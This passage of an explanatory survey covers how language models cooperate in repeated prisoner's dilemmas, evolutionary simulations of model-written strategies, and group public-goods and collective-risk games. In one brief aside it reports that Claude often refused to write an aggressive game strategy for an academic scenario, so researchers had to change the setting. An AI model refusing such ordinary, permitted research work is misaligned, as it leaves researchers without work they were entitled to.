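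A low forgiveness rate is not evidence of a grudge, because tit-for-tat has a rate of 0% yet resumes cooperation as soon as its partner does. To find a grudge like GPT-4's, researchers have to check what a model does after a partner has defected and then returned to cooperation. Lower reciprocation could be a sign of a grudge, but Gemini 3 Pro's rate is low partly because it always defected in the last round. Without that round, its reciprocation rate would be about 87%, assuming its partners cooperated in round nine as often as they did on average.

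Llama 3.3 70B's result is the strangest because it cooperated more often with partners that had just defected. An opponent could exploit this by always defecting. But in Pal and colleagues' experiment, the same model's strategy was close to generous tit-for-tat. They required a single letter with no explanation, whereas Affonso's models usually wrote some reasoning with their choice. Affonso also used a setting that makes answers more random. Neither difference obviously explains why Llama would cooperate more after a defection, and its label as an anti-reciprocator may describe its response to one prompt rather than a stable disposition.

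### Cooperation in the last round

Because the models knew the length of the games, their last-round play is informative. People typically cooperate in the last round 10% to 20% of the time. The models ranged from cooperating in most games to never doing so:

| Model | Round 1 | Round 9 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 56% | 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 65% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 59% | 59% |
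| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 100% | 61% | 32% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 87% | 54% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 63% | 30% | 0% |
| GPT-4.1 | 90% | 47% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5 Nano | 2% | 1% | 0.5% |

Opus 4.6's rate was 57%, but it probably continued to cooperate with most partners that were still cooperating. By round ten it had already started retaliating against many of the scripts. Even a grim trigger player that ignored the approaching end would be cooperating with only eight of the 13 scripts in the prisoner's dilemma, or 62%. In de Melo and colleagues' study, Claude Sonnet 4.6 cooperated with every generous partner in the final round. Sonnet 4.5 is the exception among the frontier Claude models, dropping from 61% to 32%.

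Against tit-for-tat in the standard game, Gemini 3 Pro defects only in round ten, which earns it 2 points more than cooperating throughout. Its partner loses 3 points, so their combined score falls by only one point, from 60 to 59. Affonso compares Gemini's behaviour to an economic theory in which players build a reputation for cooperation and then exploit it. A much simpler rule, "cooperate with cooperators, but defect in the last round", would produce the same results.

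Gemini 3 doesn't always follow that rule either. In de Melo and colleagues' games, it always cooperated in the last round when a generous partner also had a good reputation. When the reputation was bad, it cooperated more with partners whose faces had shown joy at mutual cooperation and regret after exploiting the model. GPT-5.2 defected against every generous partner in the last round. Someone who knows which model runs an agent can therefore choose when to defect. A partner playing against Claude, for example, could defect in the last round and expect Claude to cooperate.

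### A value or an oversight?

Affonso suggests that the Claude models may treat cooperation as valuable in itself, but accepts that they may not have applied backward induction. However, a player doesn't need backward induction to defect in the last round. As Pal and colleagues point out, defection earns more in that round whatever the player believes about its opponent. Defecting therefore only requires recognizing that no rounds remain and comparing two payoffs.

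Claude Opus 4.6 could almost certainly do this. GPT-4.1, an older model without reasoning training, did so nearly every time, and Sonnet 4.5 must have taken the last round into account in many of its games. Ignorance is therefore an unlikely explanation, though a model can fail to use information it has when choosing a move, as GPT-4 did in the Battle of the Sexes. A fixed habit of cooperating with cooperative partners would also produce this pattern.

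The models' written reasoning is some evidence of a value. Opus 4.6 used the word "fairness" 4.7 times per thousand words, compared with 1.4 for Gemini 3 Pro and 0.2 for GPT-5 Nano. Affonso reports that the frontier Claude models referred to fairness and mutual benefit even in the last round. But a model's explanation may justify a choice made for other reasons, and frequent talk of fairness could be part of Claude's style. When Affonso grouped the models by the words in their reasoning, Anthropic's formed a recognisable cluster, but OpenAI's didn't. Haiku and Opus were both in Anthropic's cluster even though they differed greatly in how much they cooperated.

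If Claude does value cooperation here, it does so only conditionally. Opus 4.6 almost never cooperated right after a defection, which fits an unwillingness to exploit a partner who has behaved well. Instructions can probably override this preference, as they did with the older Claude Sonnet 4 when Pal and colleagues told it to maximise its own points. Affonso's games set no such goal, so a player who also cares about its partner's points makes no mistake by cooperating in round ten.

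An experiment could separate these explanations by asking the model, just before the last round, which move would earn it more points. A wrong answer would point to an oversight. If the model answered correctly and still cooperated, the researchers could repeat the game and instruct it to maximise only its own points. If it then defected, that would suggest it had understood the last round in the original game and had chosen to cooperate because nobody had told it to put itself first.

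## Which strategies spread when agents copy successful ones

Claude Opus 4.6 often cooperates in a last round where it could safely defect, and a partner that expects this can gain 2 points by defecting. Claude's loss is small in one match but could matter more over time, because people tend to keep agents that earn well for them and replace those that don't. If cooperative agents earn less, they will become rare, however common they were at first.

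Tit-for-tat never outscores its partner in a match, and over ten rounds it loses to always defect by 9 points to 14. But two tit-for-tat players earn 30 points each, while two players that always defect earn 10 each. Which strategy earns more in total therefore depends on how many players use each one, so researchers simulate whole populations in which strategies that earn more become more common, as Vallinder and Hughes did in the donor game.

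### Two rules for copying success

The Moran process, which Patrick Moran described in 1958 for genetics, changes a population one player at a time:

1. Every player plays a match against every other player, and its fitness is its total payoff.
2. The program picks one player to copy, with a probability proportional to its fitness.
3. The copy replaces a player picked at random, whatever that player earned.
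4. These steps repeat until everyone has the same strategy.

Take four players who each use tit-for-tat or always defect in ten-round matches:

| Tit-for-tat players (of 4) | Each tit-for-tat player earns | Each defector earns | Chance that the next copy is tit-for-tat |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27 | 34 | 21% |
| 2 | 48 | 38 | 56% |
| 3 | 69 | 42 | 83% |

A strategy with no advantage takes over with a probability equal to its starting share of the population, so a takeover rate means little unless it is compared with that share. A lone tit-for-tat player among three defectors does worse than they do, and its 21% chance of taking over is below its 25% share. When the population starts with two of each, the tit-for-tat players do better because they can cooperate with each other. They take over in about 58% of runs, compared with the 50% expected if both strategies earned the same.

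Fermi imitation is a rule for pairs. Player i, who earned π_i, looks at another player j, who earned π_j, and adopts j's strategy with probability

1/(1 + e^(−β(π_j − π_i))).

The parameter β is the strength of selection. If two of the four players in Willis and colleagues' public goods game contribute, contributors earn 1 and free-riders earn 2. With β = 1, a contributor who looks at a free-rider copies it 73% of the time, and a free-rider who looks at a contributor copies it 27% of the time. The contributor's chance of copying the free-rider falls to 56% with β = 0.25 and rises to 98% with β = 4.

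### Tournaments with a varying chance of another round

*Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (Payne and Alloui-Cros, 2025) put language models into populations of classical strategies. Each main tournament began with two copies each of ten classical strategies, one Google model and one OpenAI model, and every agent played every other agent. The payoffs were the usual 5, 3, 1 and 0. The models' prompt included the probability that the match would end after each round and an instruction to maximise their total score.

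That chance was 10%, 25% or 75%. Against grim trigger, cooperating pays only if the chance of another round is at least one half, so it pays in the first two conditions and not in the third. The models cooperated this often:

| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 63% | 85% | 81% | 88% |
| 25% | 47% | 77% | 80% | 87% |
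| 75% | – | 2% | – | 96% |

Capability here refers to model generation, older or newer. In both conditions where cooperation could benefit the agents, each company's newer model cooperated more than its older one. In the 75% condition, the two newer models behaved in opposite ways.

Matches in that condition lasted 1.3 rounds on average, so the opening move decided most of them. GPT-4o mini kept opening with cooperation and died out after two phases. By the fifth and last phase, the population consisted of 16 copies of Gemini and eight of suspicious tit-for-tat, a variant that opens with defection. Both had done well by exploiting players that opened with cooperation. Once those players were gone, the survivors could earn only about 1 point a round from each other.

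GPT-4o mini's written explanations suggest that it noticed the 75% chance of the game ending but didn't act on it. In one, it mentions this chance and then chooses to cooperate because doing so could build trust if the game continues. In a sample of explanations from this tournament, Gemini referred to the length of the game in 146 of 148, and GPT-4o mini in 3 of 10. The prompt set a high total score as the goal, so GPT-4o mini's generosity looks more like a failure to follow that goal than a different goal.

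The population changes themselves are weak evidence. After each phase, a strategy with N copies and an average score per move of F received

N × (F/F̄)²

copies, rounded to a whole number, where F̄ is the average score of all the strategies present. A strategy with two copies gains a third only if it scores at least 12% above that average, and loses one only if it scores more than 13% below. In the 25% condition with the newer models, the population didn't change at all over five phases. Payne and Alloui-Cros regard this as a sign that 25% is a balance point between cooperation and defection, but rounding alone would hide moderate differences in success. Each tournament also ran only once.

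The last tournament added Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku and used a 10% chance that a match would end after each round. Four copies each of Claude, GPT-4o mini and Gemini played against each other, a program that guesses its opponent's strategy, and a random player. All three models cooperated in more than 92% of moves, but they differed in how often they forgave a defection. After a round in which only the partner had defected, Claude cooperated 63% of the time, GPT-4o mini 47% and Gemini 9%. Gemini, the least forgiving, finished with six copies, Claude, the most forgiving, with five, and GPT-4o mini with three.

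How Gemini plays depends a good deal on the setting, though Payne and Alloui-Cros call it ruthless. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated in 28.5% of its moves in Affonso's games of known length and in 92.5% of its moves here.

### Strategies written in advance

Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, had models write complete strategies instead of choosing each move. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each described in ordinary language 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies for the iterated prisoner's dilemma, and GPT-4o turned them all into short programs. The programs can play matches of 1,000 rounds with almost no computation, and a user can read a strategy before deploying it.

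The models also wrote strategies in two other ways. In one, the model criticised its first draft and rewrote it. In the other, it planned for a realistic situation such as a trade negotiation, with no mention of game theory, and then adapted the plan to the game. (One situation was about sharing findings with an academic colleague. Claude often refused to write an aggressive strategy for it, so the researchers changed the setting to commercial engineering.)

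The researchers then ran Moran processes with 12 players. Each player had a fixed instruction and, for every match, drew a random strategy from those written under that instruction. Some runs started with four players of each kind. Others started with eight aggressive players and two of each other kind, to test whether a population could move away from aggression.

GPT-4o's first drafts show how much the starting mix matters. Two of its aggressive strategies earn 1.81 points a round on average when they meet, and two cooperative ones earn 3.00. When the two kinds meet, the aggressive one gets 2.09 and the cooperative one 1.55. Adding up a player's average payoffs against its 11 opponents gives these totals:

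| Starting population | Aggressive player's total | Cooperative player's total | Runs that ended all aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 aggressive, 4 cooperative, 4 neutral | 22.8 | 27.2 | 14% |
| 8 aggressive, 2 cooperative, 2 neutral | 21.4 | 21.4 | 66% |

In the second population, the aggressive and cooperative players have equal totals, and the aggressive players took over about 67% of the time, as expected from their starting share. With even fewer cooperative players, the aggressive players would have had the advantage.

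Neutral strategies behaved almost exactly like cooperative ones. Both usually cooperated first and then played something close to tit-for-tat. A population that starts with equal numbers of each type therefore has, in effect, four aggressive players and eight cooperative ones, and whether the cooperative or the neutral label wins is often close to luck. The share of runs that end all aggressive is more informative than which of those two labels wins.

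### Four newer models

Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) repeated the experiment with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.4 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, running 500 Moran processes per condition. In the conditions with noise, each move had a 10% chance of flipping. The table gives the percentage of runs that ended with only aggressive strategies, with the original drafts before the arrow and the rewritten strategies after it. The figures for the two older models come from the 2025 study.

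| Model | Equal start, no noise | Equal start, noise | Aggressive majority, no noise | Aggressive majority, noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 → 19 | 16 → 28 | 66 → 49 | 59 → 63 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 → 16 | 15 → 37 | 36 → 50 | 41 → 60 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2 → 23 | 24 → 29 | 12 → 59 | 60 → 62 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2 → 21 | 20 → 36 | 24 → 56 | 61 → 73 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 → 27 | 31 → 32 | 36 → 62 | 63 → 66 |
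| GPT-5.4 Mini | 2 → 4 | 14 → 25 | 22 → 28 | 52 → 60 |

Across the four newer models and all three ways of writing strategies, aggressive strategies took over in 2% to 27% of runs that started with equal shares and had no noise, always less than their starting share of 33%. In runs that started with an aggressive majority and had noise, they took over 52% to 77% of the time.

The second range is less alarming than it sounds because aggressive players made up 67% of those populations at the start. Their share exceeded 67% in only three of the twelve combinations, all with Google models. The paper counts two, leaving out Gemini 3.1 Pro's 70% with the realistic situations. In most of these runs, aggressive players had no advantage beyond their larger starting share.

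Noise weakens cooperation in two ways. Cooperative strategies do well mainly because they earn about 3 points a round from each other, and accidental defections set off retaliation that lowers this payoff. For Claude 3.5 Sonnet's first drafts, it fell from 2.99 to 2.07. Willis and colleagues add that noise can mask aggression, because a defection might be an accident, which makes the case for retaliating less clear. When payoffs differ less, more runs depend on chance, so the results move towards the starting shares.

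Zúñiga Bolívar concludes that the provider is the strongest correlate of these outcomes, but the evidence is mixed. With first drafts, an equal start and no noise, Claude, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini all had a figure of 2%, while Google's other model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was the outlier. Its "aggressive" strategies cooperated with each other 41% of the time, which makes the labels less clear. Each company's own model also turned its strategies into programs, so coding skill could explain some of the differences, as Zúñiga Bolívar acknowledges.

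The results show no general shift between generations either. Claude Sonnet 4.6's first drafts gave almost the same result as Claude 3.5 Sonnet's with an equal start and no noise, though they resisted an aggressive majority better.

### Why criticism and rewriting help the aggressive strategies

Asking a model to criticise and rewrite its strategies raised the aggressive takeover rate in 23 of the 24 comparisons above. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest increase, from 12% to 59%. Its average payoffs per round explain most of it:

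| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Two aggressive | Aggressive against cooperative | Cooperative against aggressive | Two cooperative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First drafts | 1.00 | 1.89 | 1.89 | 2.98 |
| Rewritten | 2.43 | 2.82 | 2.77 | 3.00 |

The cooperative strategies already earned nearly the maximum for two cooperating players, so rewriting could hardly improve them. The aggressive drafts had an obvious flaw, because in a match of 1,000 rounds, early defections provoke retaliation that loses a player far more points than the defections gain, and two aggressive players can end up defecting throughout. The rewritten versions fix this by cooperating more, which is also how Willis and colleagues explain the improvement in GPT-4o's strategies.

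In a population with eight aggressive players, a cooperative player using Claude's first-draft strategies earns 66% more than an aggressive one. With the rewritten strategies, the cooperative player earns 11% more, and aggressive strategies survive far more often.

But the rewritten aggressive strategies are much milder. A population that uses only aggressive first drafts earns 1.00 point a round, while one that uses only the rewritten versions earns 2.43. Rewriting made takeovers almost five times as likely, but it raised the expected loss by less than half, from about 0.24 points a round to 0.34. The expected loss is the shortfall from 3 points multiplied by the chance of a takeover.

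GPT-4o's fall from 66% to 49%, the only decrease, has a similar cause. Against GPT-4o's aggressive first drafts, another aggressive strategy earned more than a cooperative one (1.81 versus 1.55), so a cooperative minority struggled to grow. Rewriting made the aggressive strategies more restrained, which helped the cooperative strategy more than it helped them, and the cooperative strategy then earned more against aggressive opponents (2.53 versus 2.20).

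GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies earned much less than its cooperative ones, even after rewriting. On average, rewriting raised their earnings from 45% to 58% of what the cooperative strategies earned, compared with a rise from 61% to 91% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. GPT-5.4 Mini's aggressive strategies took over in only 4% of runs from an equal start.

### From pairs to groups of hundreds

The strategies above faced one opponent at a time. In their 2026 study of groups, Willis and colleagues had models write strategies for 20-round games with 4, 16, 64 or 256 players. In the public goods game, each player contributes everything or nothing, and contributions are doubled. In the collective-risk game, contributing costs 1 unit, and everyone receives 2 units if at least half the group contributes.

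In the common-pool game, players take from a shared stock, and unrestrained players take twice as much as restrained ones. If everyone shows restraint, the stock recovers fully and each player earns 2 units a round, or 40 over the game. If nobody does, the stock runs out after one round and each player earns 4 in total.

The study has two versions, which tested different models. The first, from February 2026, tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5 Mini, DeepSeek R1, Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B. Each model wrote 512 strategies under a "collective" instruction and 512 under an "exploitative" one. The researchers then mixed each model's two sets in every proportion and measured the average payoff.

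In the public goods game, groups using only Claude's exploitative strategies earned the minimum, as if nobody had contributed. With Gemini and GPT, mixed groups did better than groups using only exploitative strategies once most players used collective ones. DeepSeek R1's groups did well even with exploitative strategies alone. In the common-pool game, unless most strategies were collective, Claude, Gemini and GPT came close to the worst possible result, while Llama and Mistral did better. Only Claude's collective strategies got the most out of the resource at every group size.

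In the collective-risk game, GPT-5 Mini's groups failed badly with 16 or more players. Some of its strategies assumed that players would take turns, such as even-numbered players contributing in even rounds, although the prompt ruled out such arrangements. When the other players didn't follow this schedule, which they didn't know about, these strategies usually defected to punish them.

The study offers limited evidence that more recent models tend to produce worse outcomes when agents put individual gain first, although the abstract of this version states this and later work cites the study for it. Mistral 7B's collective and exploitative strategies were nearly the same, with an average gap of 0.1 standard deviations in the public goods game, against 1.4 for Claude. Mistral's groups therefore did relatively well under exploitative instructions partly because Mistral hardly followed them.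 Llama and Mistral also failed to turn some of their ideas into working programs, which probably left them with simpler strategies. DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, did best with exploitative strategies in the public goods game, which does not fit the claim.

The first version does support the claim that more capable models carry out either instruction more effectively. Claude wrote both the collective strategies that managed the common pool best and the exploitative ones that did the most damage in the public goods game. With more capable models, the result depended more on what the user asked for.

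The current version tests only Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini, all recent models, so it can't compare model generations. It also replaces each instruction with four near-synonyms, such as "altruistic" and "prosocial" or "selfish" and "opportunistic", so the results depend less on one word. Almost all the synonyms produced strategies closer to those of their own group than to those of the opposing group. The exception was "collective" itself, which produced strategies closer to the selfish ones in the common-pool game for all three models.

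### What users would copy

Both versions also simulate users who choose a model and an instruction and switch when others earn more. In the first version, 512 users played in groups of 4 or 64. The 64 highest earners kept their agents, and the rest copied other users in proportion to those users' payoffs, with occasional random changes. In groups of 64, Claude with the exploitative instruction was the most common choice at the end of all 100 runs of the public goods and collective-risk games, and of 98 runs of the common-pool game. DeepSeek's exploitative strategies, which had been the least harmful in the public goods game, were never the most common. A less harmful strategy leaves more for free-riders in the same group to take, so the free-riders earn more and other users copy them.

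The current version uses Fermi imitation. With β = 1 and 16 games per generation, the populations ended up as follows. Welfare here is how far the average payoff gets from the lowest possible value to the highest:

| Game | Collective instruction, groups of 4 | Collective instruction, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 10% | 63% | 4% |
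| Collective risk | 19% | 9% | 57% | 23% |
| Common pool | 54% | 20% | 90% | 14% |

In large groups, selfish instructions spread and welfare collapsed in all three games. The 23% in the collective-risk game is roughly what a group of 64 gets when nobody contributes. It is above zero because a group that contributes but misses the target does even worse. The results were nearly the same when each agent played only four games per generation.

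In the large public goods game, stronger selection reduced the share of players who ended with a collective instruction, from 23% at β = 0.25 to 4% at β = 4. In the common-pool game with groups of four, it also cut the collective share, to 12%, but welfare rose to 94%. Selfish strategies from Gemini had taken over most of that population, and in small groups they took little enough to preserve the stock. Gemini's selfish strategies were more likely than the other models' to open with cooperation, which the researchers think is a key reason they did well when playing one another.

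These simulations assume that users can see what other people's agents earn and can switch agents freely. Successful strategies would spread more slowly if users were loyal to a brand, tied to a subscription, or unaware of what competing agents earn.

### Why reciprocity works in pairs and fails in large groups

In a two-player game, retaliation punishes only the defector. If a partner responds to a defection by defecting, the defector's payoff drops from 5 points a round to 1. In a public goods group of 64, a member who stops contributing takes 2/64, or about 0.03 units, from the free-rider and the same amount from each of the 62 other members. Because this is the only available response, knowing who the free-rider is doesn't help much. In the current version, players see only how many others cooperated, so they can't tell who the free-rider is. But large groups also did poorly in the first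 version, where the prompt told models that everyone could see everyone's actions.

Large groups can still sustain cooperation in theory. If everyone stopped contributing for good after a single defection, contributing would be in each player's interest in a group of 64 whenever the chance of another round was at least about 0.49, compared with one third in four-player groups like Li and Shirado's. But it is implausible that 63 players would all react to one defection. If each opponent cooperates 99% of the time, the chance that all of them cooperate in a given round is 97% with three opponents and 53% with 63, so such a strict group of 64 would break down almost at once.

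Tolerant strategies have the opposite problem, because they can go on contributing while others free-ride. The study includes a typical collective strategy that Claude wrote for the public goods game. It contributes whenever at least half of its opponents did so in the previous round, so 33 players using it in a group of 64 would keep contributing even if the other 31 never did. Each contributor would earn 1.03 units a round, barely more than the 1 unit everyone gets when nobody contributes, while each free-rider would earn 2.03.

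The same dilution affects the shared stock. If one player stops showing restraint, the stock in the next round is 16% lower in a group of four, but less than 1% lower in a group of 64. Players in the larger group therefore have little chance of noticing the change and little reason to react.

Group size also changes whom an agent meets. If half of all users choose collective agents and groups form at random, one in 16 groups of four consists only of collective agents. These groups earn far more than the rest, and other users copy them. Biologists call this group selection. A group of 64 effectively never consists only of collective agents, since the chance is one half to the power of 64. Nearly every group of that size has a similar mix, and within each group free-riders earn more than contributors.

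Zúñiga Bolívar notes that his results, in which cooperation usually beats aggression, appear to conflict with those of the first group study, in which exploitation usually wins. He suggests that the copying rule or population size could be responsible. The studies also differ in length, with 1,000 rounds in one and 20 in the other. But the group study compares groups of 4 and 64 with the same models, rules and copying method, and cooperation declines far more in the larger groups. Differences between models or copying rules therefore aren't needed to explain why cooperation can do well in pairs and badly in large groups.

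## Whether models change their cooperation when the incentives change

A model that contributes in every round may have worked out that contributing increases its payoff, or it may contribute out of habit. Changing the incentives can distinguish these explanations, but such tests gave mixed results in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, by Trung-Kiet Huynh and colleagues, tests this more thoroughly, using a game in which the value of contributing depends on one number in the prompt.

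### When contributing pays

Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, every player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared account and then sees what the others put in. Nobody gets these units back. If the account reaches the target of 120 units by the end, all players keep whatever they have left. If it holds less, everyone loses everything with probability p. The fair share is an equal split of the target, which is 20 units per player, or 2 per round.

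Meeting the target exactly leaves each player with 20 units for certain. If nobody contributes, each keeps 40 units with probability 1 − p, an average of 40(1 − p). Meeting the target is therefore better for the group when

20 > 40(1 − p), which means p > 1/2.

Depending on p, the average payoff is highest when either nobody contributes or everyone contributes their fair share, because contributions are wasted if they exceed 120 units or leave the account short of 120. At p = 0.1, players average 36 units if nobody contributes and 20 if everyone contributes their fair share. At p = 0.9, the averages are 4 and 20.

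When p = 0, players keep their money whether or not they meet the target. A contribution then costs the contributor money and helps nobody, so neither caution nor generosity can explain contributing.

Even at high risk, contributing makes sense only if the others contribute too. One player can add at most 40 of the 120 units, so if the other five give nothing, any contribution is wasted. Everyone contributing the fair share is then an equilibrium, and so is no one contributing.

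### What five models contributed

Huynh and colleagues tested one model from each of five developers, choosing models that a company might plausibly use to run many agents. Each model played against its own copies, with ten games at each of eleven risk levels from 0 to 1. The prompt called the pot a "climate account" and mentioned that the target was an average of 2 units per player per round. It did not give the players a goal. These are the average contributions per player:

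| Model | p = 0 | p = 0.1 | p = 0.9 | Games that met the target, all risks | Average expected payoff, all risks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 20.6 | 21.2 | 98% | 18.9 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 100% | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 20.0 | 19.8 | 70% | 19.2 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.4 | 18.4 | 2% | 10.9 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 31.9 | 38.2 | 100% | 5.0 |
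| Best for the group | 0 | 0 | 20 | – | 25.5 |

Four models gave about the fair share at every positive risk, and Grok gave far more. All the models except GPT-5.6 Luna also contributed at zero risk, and Luna gave as much at p = 0.1 as at p = 0.9. In the original experiment with people, which used the same rules, no group met the target at p = 0.1, but half did at p = 0.9.

A very cautious player might also give the same amount at every positive risk. Even at p = 0.1, such a player would prefer a certain 20 units to a 90% chance of 40. Contributions at zero risk are therefore better evidence of habit.

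Qwen's groups failed because 95% of its players paid nothing in round ten, after almost always paying 2 units in rounds one to nine. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player always gains by defecting in the last round, but here defecting can lower the player's expected payoff. For example, if a player has 22 units left, the account holds 108, and the other five will pay 2 each, then paying 2 leaves the player with 20 units for certain, while paying nothing leaves 22 with probability 1 − p. Paying is better on average whenever p is above 1/11 (about 9%).

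Qwen skipped the last payment both with copies of itself and with five scripted partners that had paid 2 units in every round. With the scripted partners, it missed the target in 47 of 50 games, each time by exactly 2 units. Skipping would make sense among copies if each player expected the others to skip too, because one payment could not then save the group.

Grok's players, by contrast, contributed too much. Their groups met the target in about round seven, but each player then contributed another 13 units on average, with no further benefit. Grok's and Gemini's groups always met the target, but Gemini's players kept four times as much as Grok's.

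### Stating a goal

To find out whether moral language caused the contributions, Huynh and colleagues removed the climate theme, the word "disaster" and the statement that the group "must" reach its target. Most models still contributed at zero risk. The researchers then kept the neutral wording and added that only the player's own final cash mattered:

| Model | p = 0, original prompt | p = 0, neutral wording | p = 0, goal stated | p = 0.1, goal stated | p = 0.9, goal stated |
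|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 18.0 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 19.9 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| Qwen3-235B | 18.0 | 18.1 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 39.8 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

When given this goal, Haiku and Gemini almost stopped contributing at zero risk. They could evidently tell that contributing was pointless, but they did it anyway when no goal was stated. At p = 0.1 they still gave the fair share, which may be habit or extreme caution.

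Only Luna moved from a small contribution at low risk to the fair share at high risk. Its play at p = 0.1 was still not optimal, because none of its groups met the target and the 7.7 units contributed per player were wasted. Qwen gave a little more at high risk, but never enough to meet the target. The researchers tested only one version of the goal, and did not test a goal of helping the group, so the result doesn't show whether stating a goal of any kind would make models respond more to the payoffs.

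The models also differed in how much they depended on incidental wording. When the researchers deleted the reference to 2 units per round and a similar example, Gemini still split the target exactly, but Qwen's contributions rose from about 18 units to 35. Qwen's groups then always met the target, but they earned half as much as before because they contributed far more than needed. Another rewording, which kept every rule and the reference to 2 units, cut Grok's contributions from 35 units to 21.

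### Knowing which plan pays more

In separate calls that did not affect the game, the researchers asked one player in each group whether contributing 2 units every round and meeting the target gave a higher average payoff than contributing nothing and missing it, at risks of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. Haiku was right every time, Gemini 99% of the time and Luna 84%. At a risk of 0.1, the three models correctly chose contributing nothing in 88 of 90 answers. The same players contributed about 20 units at both low and high risk.

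GPT-4 had shown a similar gap when it predicted its partner's alternation but did not act on it. Here, though, the original prompt never told players to maximise their average payoff, so a player could answer correctly and still prefer a guaranteed 20 units. The researchers did not ask the question at p = 0, where caution could not explain the gap.

Qwen made a different error. It chose to pay nothing in all 90 answers, even at p = 0.9. When asked for the average payoff from paying nothing at that risk, it gave the correct figure of 4 units in 29 of 30 answers, yet it still ranked this plan above one that leaves 20 units for certain.

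### Partners that follow a script

Players may also contribute because they expect others to. To test this, the researchers put one model with five scripted partners that either always paid nothing or always paid 4 units. The model does best by paying nothing in both cases, because the group can't meet the target in the first and meets it without the model in the second. The models paid something in all 500 games.

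The models didn't know that their partners were scripted, so an early payment could be a reasonable attempt to start cooperation. But by about round six, the earlier moves had settled the outcome. Later payments could not help whatever the partners did:

| Model | Total paid, partners pay 0 | Total paid, partners pay 4 | Paid after the outcome was settled, partners pay 0 | Paid after the outcome was settled, partners pay 4 |
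|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7.8 | 15.3 | 0.1 | 1.1 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 13.9 | 10.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 8.5 | 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 29.9 | 20.4 | 12.1 | 8.1 |
| Grok 4.20 | 30.7 | 32.9 | 11.1 | 16.2 |

Haiku, Gemini and Luna almost never contributed once the outcome was settled, so their habit of contributing is not completely fixed. Qwen and Grok kept contributing, perhaps partly because the prompt listed each contribution but not the total, so they had to add it up themselves. Qwen even contributed more when its partners gave nothing than when they gave their share.

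The four models other than Grok responded to their partners' behavior but hardly at all to risk. With scripted partners that always contributed 0, 2 or 4 units, partner type explained 69% to 92% of the variation in each of these models' contributions. Risk explained at most 5%, even including its interaction with partner type, whereas it would explain 50% for a player that always made the most profitable choice.

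### One missed payment in a mixed group

Players who contribute exactly their fair share leave the group no margin for error. Groups of six Gemini players always met the target, but groups of five Gemini players and one Qwen player met it in only 11 of 30 games. If Qwen's players had contributed 2 units instead of nothing in round ten, and nobody else had changed their moves, 298 of the 323 failed groups that included Qwen would have succeeded.

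Five Haiku players and one Qwen player met the target in all 30 games. The Haiku players contributed about 21 units each, which gave the group about 5 extra units, more than enough to cover the Qwen player's shortfall of 2. Grok's extra contributions helped weak partners even more, and a single Grok player helped five Qwen players meet the target in 25 of 30 games. But generous partners also led to free-riding, and Luna contributed only 10.5 units when it played with five Grok players.

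### Population size and which model spreads

Huynh and colleagues simulated what would happen if agents copied higher earners, using Fermi imitation and the payoffs from these games. In a population of one group of six, selection favoured Qwen at all three risks they tested (p = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9). At p = 0.9, groups met the target 47% of the time under selection, compared with 76% if the model were picked at random. In a population of 30 agents in randomly formed groups of six, selection overwhelmingly favoured Gemini at p = 0.5 and p = 0.9, but still favoured Qwen at p = 0.1.

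Players in the same group face the same lottery, so whoever contributes less always has the higher expected payoff. Suppose one Qwen player and five Gemini players miss the target at p = 0.9 because Qwen withholds its last contribution. Qwen's expected payoff is then 2.2 units, and each Gemini player's is 2.0. If these six are the whole population, Qwen looks like the best model to copy.

In a population of one Qwen agent and 29 Gemini agents, each Gemini agent has a 5 in 29 chance of being in Qwen's group. If that group fails and the others succeed, Qwen gets 2.2 units, while Gemini agents average about 17 because most of them are in groups that succeeded.

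This is compatible with Willis and colleagues' finding that cooperation does badly in large groups, because every group here still has six players and only the number of agents outside the group grows. Gemini's advantage appears with as few as seven or eight agents, but it depends on which models compete, and the researchers report that removing one can change the winner.

### Partners who change every round

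Replacing the partner after every round of a prisoner's dilemma changes the incentives, because retaliation can no longer protect cooperation. In the human data that Gao and Raffo used, people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner and 28.5% with changing ones. Most of the five small open models did not show a similar drop. Qwen 2.5 7B cooperated in every round in both conditions, and Gemma 7B fell only from 93% to 88%. Phi Mini MoE and Llama 3.1 8B cooperated more with changing partners, with Phi rising from 28% to 50%.

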